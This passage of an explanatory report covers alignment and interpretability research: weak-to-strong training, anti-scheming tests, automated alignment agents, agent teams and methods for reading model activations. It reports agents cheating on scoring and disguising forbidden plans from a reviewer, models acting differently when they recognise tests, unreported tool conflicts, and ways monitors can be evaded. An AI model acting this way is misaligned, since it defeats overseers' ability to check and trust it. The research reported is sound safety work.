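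When the team tried the method on the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is the poorest result and probably the most relevant, because RLHF uses a reward model to supervise everything else. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy first rose and then fell as the student began to fit the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its bounds, the main limits come from the weak teacher and the training objective, and it warns against training the student for too long.

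Burns and colleagues also named two ways in which their experiment was probably easier than the real problem. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, but no superhuman text exists for a future model to learn from. A future model will also have learned in detail how humans err, and may imitate those errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small network's. The team presented its methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products.

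In 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a pair of small models and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

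The 0.97 figure probably overstates what the agents found. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which gave them many chances to fit the test. Some also cheated. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an agent that noticed the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and told the strong model to pick it, ignoring the teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries. A better test is to apply the leading method to subjects the agents had not developed it for, where it scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The runner-up worked on maths but made coding performance worse.

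Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it was one that had scored 0.78. The company tried only one idea, so the result doesn't rule out the approach working at scale, but there is still no public evidence that weak-to-strong training has improved a released model.

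### Training against scheming

A model is scheming when it pursues an unwanted goal while appearing to cooperate. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on training intended to reduce scheming. This work deals more directly than RLHF with models that behave well only when observed.

The models may have recognised the tests, which could make the result misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real work and in none of those it recognises. If it recognises 20% of the tests before training, researchers will measure misbehaviour at 8%. If training changes nothing except that the model now recognises 80% of them, researchers will measure 2%. Measured misbehaviour would fall by three-quarters, although the model would behave exactly as before in real use.

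A fall in the measured rate of misbehavior could mean that the model has improved, that it has become better at recognizing tests, or both. Researchers cannot tell which by running more tests of the same kind. They need either tests that the model cannot distinguish from real work, or a way to detect when it recognizes a test without saying so, which interpretability may offer.

### Automated alignment researchers

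In August 2026, Anthropic researchers gave AI agents a wider set of problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults that already had public tests, including deception, leaking private information, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy, which here means giving way to a user's false belief.

For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, train the small model on test questions, or damage its performance in maths, general knowledge or following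 instructions.

The score for each test is the percentage of the possible improvement that training achieved. If a model was honest in 40% of cases and training raised that to 88%, it gained 48 of a possible 60 points, for a score of 80%. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Scores of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%, so an agent gained little by perfecting two tests and neglecting the third.

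Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, models trained with the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also ran longer simulated conversations with the auditing tool Petri and found improvement for almost every fault.

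The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and were given up to eight hours each to develop a proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had made proposals. Anthropic declines to call this a direct comparison, because the human researchers got one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents revised their work many times.

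Chen and colleagues also urge caution because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be inflated by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. Anthropic's example of deception can also mislead, because it compares the agents' 85% with an average of 20% for six researchers' proposals. The company puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%.

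An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human participants $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

#### A test on a larger model

The experiment closest to a product used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on Petri's scale, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected any data that made the model better at recognising tests. This guards against the problem in the anti-scheming work, but only as far as such recognition can be measured.

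Anthropic says the winning data is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison favours the agent, which worked to reduce ten faults and was scored on the same ten, while production training has to deal with many others. The agent's work was a demonstration, and Anthropic trained the released model in its usual way.

#### Errors that nobody notices

All of this work relied on tests that already existed. But in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much of alignment research has no such test because it requires judgement on questions where people are unreliable too. Automated research on those questions could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents catch. The company would then be wrongly confident that its next model was aligned. This could happen even if the agents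 were honest and trying to help.

Chen and colleagues accept the point and confine their claims to faults that researchers can already measure. Even there, a monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The agents, reviewer and monitor were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning.

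### From one agent to a team

Developers mostly train and test a model as a single assistant with one user. But customers increasingly run several copies together, and a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If good behaviour depends on the setting in which a model learned it, alignment research may have changed the models less than single-agent tests suggest.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on 12 tasks. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as consultants on business problems modelled on cases in which US regulators had taken action against a company. In the other two, they wrote software. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics.

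Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. About a fifth of that gap arose because single agents sometimes refused a consulting job, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. An AI judge gave these scores, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the single agents' proposals 0.72 and the teams' 0.38.

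The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split the job into parts, and the agents working on each part stopped considering the whole job. For example, an agent that was asked for a financial projection made one without considering how the plan would affect people. Some agents with broader roles raised objections, but the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

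Newer models narrowed the gap on some tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on a consulting task and a medical task but stayed the same size on a third task, recommending news articles. Shen and colleagues found no similar gap for two OpenAI models, but this is not reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

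#### Restoring the behaviour

A follow-up paper, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), explores ways to make teams behave as well as single agents. In the main task, agents built a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient.

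No program could meet both goals. The test group had 28 patients with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brings the average cost to $1,445 per patient. The agents had to give up one goal, and teams missed more sepsis cases than single agents did. Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases caught, was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about 35 points lower for teams of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. For two less capable models, the difference was between one and five points.

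The order changed on a news recommendation task, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore cannot infer how well a model will behave in a team from its capability or from its behaviour on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies on the sepsis task:

| Change to the team | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work, with or without a focus on safety | Did not close it |
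| Agents share a group chat | Narrowed it partly for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 |
| The manager writes a safety document before dividing the work | Narrowed it modestly and inconsistently |
| One agent is responsible for the safety of the whole system and may change any part | Worked for three models, unevenly for the other two |
| Safety document and safety lead together | Brought teams into the range of single agents |

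The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the news task, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. The failure of reviews is surprising, since many managers would try adding a reviewer first. The best-fitting explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data or to repair the harm when they found it.

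A statistical analysis supports this explanation. Whether anyone in a run had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The evidence was weaker on the news task, where these behaviours explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models were Anthropic's, so the remedies may not carry over to other companies' models.

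The successful remedies changed the team's organisation without changing the model's weights. This makes them easy to adopt, but a customer who builds a team without a safety lead gets no benefit from them.

### Better alignment or just better models

More capable models tend to make fewer mistakes of every kind, so their scores on safety tests may rise even if safety research contributes nothing. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present this general progress as progress on safety. To find out which tests were open to safetywashing, they gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score by combining its results on 12 standard tests, using the combination on which the models differed most. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability.

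Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences had correlations of 79% and 62% with general capability. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By this standard, the preference measures were hardly distinct from capability tests, and a company could improve its "alignment" score just by training a larger model.

This is strong evidence about those two measures, but it does not show that alignment training achieves nothing, because comparing different models does not isolate the effect of a particular method on one of them. InstructGPT is a counterexample. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's weights to those of GPT-3 itself, which scale cannot explain. But they were judging mainly how helpful the answers were, so the critics could reply that RLHF was just another way to make a better product.

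The automated researchers' results are harder to explain away because Chen and colleagues tested the same model before and after training. However, their capability check disqualified only methods that made the model less capable, so general improvement could still account for some of the gains. But half an hour of training, mostly on material built from the model's own answers, is unlikely to have raised general ability enough to close most of the gap on deception.

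The studies of agent teams are also evidence against the idea that more capable models are automatically safer. On the sepsis task, the most capable model lost the most when it moved from working alone to working in a team, so general progress in capability would have made this problem worse.

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test also report how strongly its scores correlate with capability. If the correlation is high, a rising score may reflect a larger training budget, so the developer needs other evidence to credit its alignment team, such as a comparison of one model before and after training. A test with a low correlation can still be a bad test, because it could measure something irrelevant.

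## How interpretability methods read a model

A behavioural test shows what a model does but not why, so a model that recognises the test without saying so can still pass it. Interpretability researchers instead examine the computation that produces the answer. They study activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. Activations change with every word, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

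A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In the first layer this list holds little more than the identity of the token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token. Most interpretability methods are attempts to work out what the list represents in the layers between.

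### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is a single number. Researchers first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, such as one that was active whenever the text concerned cats. A primer on the blog Astral Codex Ten explains that they instead found concepts represented by combinations of neurons. For example, neurons 1 and 2 active together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Someone who saw only that neuron 1 was active could not tell whether it meant "cat" or "chair".

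The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons, called a direction, and letting the directions overlap. The overlap works because only a few concepts matter at any one moment.

Two numbers are enough to store three concepts this way. For example, cats could be the direction (1, 0), chairs (−0.5, 0.87) and bread (−0.5, −0.87). We measure how strongly an activation expresses a concept by taking its dot product with the concept's direction, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A text about cats produces the activation (1, 0), which scores 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the others. If we treat concepts with negative scores as absent, this reading is correct. A text about cats and chairs produces the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), which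 scores 0.5 for both cats and chairs, so the reading identifies the right concepts but at half their strength. A text about all three produces (0, 0), so every concept scores 0 and none can be detected.

Real models have far more dimensions than this example. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1%, compared with 50% here. Most interpretability methods therefore look for directions rather than single neurons. Some researchers claimed in 2026 that single neurons are readable after all, but this is disputed.

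### Linear probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from examples they have labelled, such as true and false statements, and fit a weight for each number in the activation. The probe then computes

p = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of fitted weights, *b* is an offset, and the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*), converts any number *z* into a probability between 0 and 1.

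For a probe with *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −0.5, the activation (2, 1) produces a sum of 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probe gives an 82% probability that the concept is present. For (0.5, 1), the sum is −0.75 and the probability is 32%.

What a probe detects depends on its labelled examples. If all the false statements in the training set are about money, the probe may detect money instead of falsehood. Astral Codex Ten also raises the possibility that a model has several directions for what people treat as one concept, such as one for cats in biology and another for cats as pets. A probe trained on one may then miss the other.

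An accurate probe can also mislead. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) points out that a probe may recover information that a model encodes but does not use. A probe can also stop working if a developer trains against it. Penalising a model whenever a probe detects dishonesty rewards any change that lowers the probe's score, including one that moves the concept to a different direction without reducing the dishonesty.

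### Steering

Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. Researchers take an activation *h*, add a multiple of a direction *v*, and let the model continue from the altered activation:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the concept. Researchers can also remove the direction from the activation, which is called ablation. In the example above, adding 2 × (1, 0) to the activation (0.5, 1) gives (2.5, 1) and raises the probe's probability from 32% to 90%. That increase follows from arithmetic alone, so evidence that the direction matters has to come from the model's output. The output should change in the way expected for that concept, and change less when researchers add a random direction of the same size.

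*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) steered 19 language models from five families towards 300 words. In 18 of the models, adding a word's direction about halfway through the model made that word the top-scoring candidate for at least 92% of the words. The rate for Qwen3-8B was only 52%, but it rose to nearly 99% when the direction was added about three-quarters of the way through. A steering experiment may therefore fail only because the researchers chose the wrong layer.

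A successful steering experiment can also mislead. A large steering coefficient α can push activations outside the model's normal range, and the output may become incoherent. Steering towards "mouse" may also make the model more likely to write "mouse" without changing its reasoning. Even a clean result shows only that a direction can cause a behaviour, not that it usually does. Ablation is a better test of whether it usually does, because removing a direction the model relies on should weaken the behaviour.

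### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering both require researchers to decide in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a large learned set, and it needs no labels for training. It takes an activation *x* and computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*enc *x* + *b*enc)

*x̂* = *W*dec *f* + *b*dec

The first line is the encoder. It gives every feature a strength, and the ReLU function replaces negative strengths with zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation, which is what superposition would require. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

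loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of features. Researchers also fix the length of each feature's direction, because otherwise training could avoid the second penalty by shrinking every feature's strength and lengthening its direction to match.

The larger λ is, the less detail the network keeps. Suppose an activation contains two unrelated concepts, one with strength 1.0 and one with strength 0.3. For a concept of true strength *a*, the network minimises (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*. The minimum is at *f* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative.

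| λ | Strong feature | Weak feature | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.09 |

Raising λ shrinks every feature and removes the weak ones first. With fewer active features, the result is easier to read but less complete. A setting that keeps the topic of the conversation could remove a faint sign of deception. Setting λ to 0 avoids this loss but also removes the pressure on the network to use only a few readable features.

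The features have no names, so a person or another model has to study the texts that activate each one most strongly and guess what they have in common. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and different teams produced different sets of features for the same model. The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its training data. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system, then studied it with a sparse autoencoder trained on general text. The autoencoder had a feature for one of the model's habits, adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits. These weaknesses help explain why sparse autoencoders have done poorly on some practical tasks.

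### Attribution graphs

A list of active features shows what a model represents but not how it used those features to reach an answer. Researchers build an attribution graph to trace the steps. They start with one prompt and one answer, find the active features in each layer, and estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

The estimate multiplies a feature's strength by a slope, which is how much the answer's score changes for each extra unit of strength. If a feature has a strength of 2 and the slope is 0.4, its estimated contribution is 0.8. The same calculation between pairs of features gives the links in the graph. Researchers then drop the small contributions so that a person can follow the graph.

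In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) rigged a tool for running code so that it returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In a graph of this case, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model called the tool, and it contributed more to the answer than a feature for the tool's result did. The model had therefore worked out the answer in advance and relied on that more than on the tool.

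The method has all the gaps and doubtful labels of the features it uses. Its slopes are also exact only for small changes. If a feature has already pushed an answer's score as high as it will go, its slope is close to zero, and the graph may show no contribution from it even though removing it would change the answer. Researchers usually hold fixed which earlier tokens the model draws on, so the graph does not explain why it draws on those tokens. Each graph also covers only one answer, and a different prompt may involve quite different steps.

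### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study.

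Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the two parts on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the verbalizer would begin with readable English. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer when the reconstructor came closer to the original activation. Their measure is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ variance of the activations)

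An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means it is a perfect copy. The summaries alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8. At 0.7, the description leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and that part could contain what an investigator is looking for.

The main advantage of a verbalizer is that researchers don't have to ask it a question. With a related tool, the activation oracle, they ask questions such as whether a model has recognised a test, but the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes to the wording of the questions moved the scores by up to ten points in either direction. A verbalizer gets the same instructions every time, so a mention of a test in its output is stronger evidence that the model recognised one.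 Anthropic has used the method in its audits of new models.

#### Why good reconstruction is not enough

The training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, even if those descriptions are false. For example, a verbalizer might describe every activation from a tax record as a letter from a king. If the reconstructor has learned to turn that phrase back into tax-record activations, the reconstruction will be excellent even though the description is wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a false account of what the activation does.

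In early experiments without the summaries, some of Anthropic's verbalizers began producing garbled text while reconstruction improved. The finished versions write readable English, but their output contains many false claims about the text the model is reading. When the text was a passage on Korean historical records, one verbalizer's output named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Reconstruction kept improving as training continued, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

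Anthropic checked whether the two parts had developed a private code in the wording of the descriptions. Rephrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact words. The check cannot establish that the descriptions are true, because a false claim is still false after it is translated.

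*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a further result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. The activations therefore contained useful information that was hard to recover from the descriptions.

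#### Checking a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more when it recurs over several tokens. In their tests, broad claims were true more often than specific ones, and repeated claims more often than isolated ones. On average, deleting a true claim also hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to judge single claims.

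These tests covered claims about the text, which anyone can check against the original, but there is no such original for claims about the model's reasoning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, because a description can be right about the topic and wrong about the intention. Tests of claims about reasoning are difficult to design. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave a Qwen model tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where the model invented a result without admitting it. It then tested whether the descriptions showed that the model represented the result as false. Scores varied so much between training runs that the test could not show which version of the method was better.

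Steering the model is another way to check the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a rhyming couplet that Opus 4.6 was likely to finish with "rabbit" and changed the rabbit references in the description to mouse ones. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then steered the model with the difference. The model then tended to end the line with "mouse" or "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time and some lines were garbled.

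A second experiment gives better evidence that descriptions can capture reasoning. The instructions rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often, even though the edit contained no odd number for it to copy. But the result was fragile, and the model's original behaviour did not reappear when the researchers tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public service.

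### Verbalizable representations and the J-space

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that uses less compute to turn activations into words. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, identifies which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final layer moves when researchers slightly change each number in an earlier layer. The team averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts to get one matrix *J* for each layer. Averaging matters because a single text would mix the general meaning of an activation with its particular use in that text. To read an activation *h*, the lens computes

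softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

The matrix *J* estimates the activation's effect on the final layer, and norm rescales the result. *W*, the model's own matrix for scoring tokens, then produces scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. Each word also has its own direction in each layer, which researchers can use to steer the model.

The J-space is the set of all activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually 25 at most. Gurnee and colleagues, who worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, found meaningful content in the J-space only from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end, and it accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in activations.

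#### What the experiments measured

In one test, the researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden step like this one, similar swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

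To test whether the J-space matters more than other activations, the team built a representation of each hidden concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part held only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. The 28% figure fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

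Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This test used only eight passages.

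The team then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to produce. Under the heaviest version, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell from near perfect to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging a text's tone was almost unaffected, while summarising and translation fell well below Haiku 4.5's level. In its plain-language summary, Anthropic says the model lost its "higher-order cognitive functions", which is rather broad for results that varied so much by task.

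#### What the authors claim, and the objections

Gurnee and colleagues claim that models maintain a small set of representations that they can report, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. They compare this to global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They compare only function and take no position on whether models have experiences.

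The J-space supports verbal reports partly because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The reasoning results are more surprising, because the definition didn't require a hidden step like "spider" to pass through those directions.

Anthropic invited outside reviews, which appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They also list differences from the brain. Loops between brain regions sustain a thought and, in their theory, particular neurons carry it, whereas the J-space has no dedicated neurons. The J-space also has about 25 active concepts, while people can usually hold three or four in mind, though later analysis suggested that the 25 form only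 about six coherent ideas.

In the same commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts that models have a working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. His group reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer, which is the best evidence that the finding is not specific to Claude. But Nanda expects many false positives and considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He takes no strong view on the workspace comparison.

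In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) are also agnostic about the workspace. They show that the lens favours directions in which a small change keeps a strong and consistent effect as it spreads through the network. Some of the J-space's apparent properties may therefore come from how the lens selects directions.

The lens also cannot name a concept that takes more than one token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a document, appears as two separate words. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) identifies a more basic limitation. The lens measures influence on the output, so content that is present but has no current influence gives a reading near zero. Finding no sign of deception in the J-space therefore doesn't show that the model has no deceptive plan, and Gurnee and colleagues say they would not rely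 on the lens alone for monitoring.

### What each method costs, and which can run on live traffic

The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the extra arithmetic operations each method needs to read one activation in one layer. The estimates assume a model with 30 billion weights, 5,000 numbers in each activation and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, and a sparse autoencoder with 100,000 features. For comparison, the model itself needs about 60 billion operations to process one token, or two for each weight.

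| Method | Human work | Computation to prepare | Extra operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelling examples for every concept | Very little | 10,000 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Naming features, partly automated | Expensive training | 1 billion |
| J-lens, full word list | Interpreting lists of words | Moderate, once for each model | 1.6 billion |
| Natural language autoencoder | Reading and checking descriptions | Training two language models | 30 trillion |

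The probe adds about one six-millionth to the model's computation. The sparse autoencoder and J-lens add 2% to 3%, though reading the J-lens for a single chosen word takes no more computation than a probe. The natural language autoencoder multiplies the computation by 500, because it generates about 500 tokens for each token it examines.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, after initial training on summaries, further training of a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. The J-lens takes much less compute. Nanda found that ten texts of 128 tokens were enough, which for the model in the table would mean about 50,000 backward passes, the calculations that produce the slopes. Attribution graphs have no comparable figure per token, because researchers build each one for a single answer,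 and somebody then has to interpret it.

Live monitoring means examining every conversation as it happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider their method infeasible even for every token of a large training run, and impractical for a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They suggest probes and sparse autoencoders might scale to this work, and Gurnee and colleagues believe the J-lens could flag transcripts in bulk. A developer could therefore run a method that needs little compute on every conversation and reserve attribution graphs and written descriptions for the ones it flags.

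Checking those cases may then cost more than the computation. If one conversation in 1,000 involves deception, and a probe catches 90% of such cases while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, then 100,000 conversations produce 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Investigators would have to examine about 12 flagged conversations for each real case they found.

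## What investment in interpretability has yielded

Developers fund interpretability mainly so they can check a model without relying on how it behaves during a test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wanted something like a brain scan that could find a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and thought extremely powerful systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

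Amodei set a target for Anthropic's interpretability work to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also expected a commercial advantage, because some customers need to explain the decisions they make with AI. A lender, for example, may have to tell an applicant why it refused a loan.

Many interpretability researchers hoped to reverse-engineer whole models by breaking each network into understandable parts and explaining how they work together. Detecting problems is a less ambitious target, because a company can do it without understanding a model that thoroughly.

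### The turn towards practical problems

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was the first of the two large groups to lower its ambitions publicly. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to use sparse autoencoders to recognise harmful requests, particularly ones unlike the training examples, since attackers keep changing their wording. They compared them with an ordinary linear probe.

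The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One that combined about 20 features worked on familiar requests but was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

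This task favoured probes, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. The autoencoders helped the team spot misleading patterns in its dataset, which may have improved the baseline. The result was still a serious setback for a method that had taken up much of the field's effort, and the team gave autoencoders lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues described a wider move away from full reverse-engineering. They recommended choosing a practical safety problem, trying the simplest method first and measuring progress on a concrete task.

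Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now mainly studies misalignment that a model does not put into words, and the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

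One reason for the change is that it may be getting harder to detect a model's misbehaviour from its written reasoning and actions. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, a monitor that reads only text will miss more of it. Lindsey also cites recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of these incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

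The two teams changed their approach for different reasons. DeepMind's did so after its favoured method lost a comparison, while Lindsey argues mainly that the work is urgent. One drawback of the new approach is that a team planning 6 to 18 months ahead may neglect methods for much more capable systems. But practical work also produces measurable failures, as DeepMind's comparison did.

### The claim that neurons are readable

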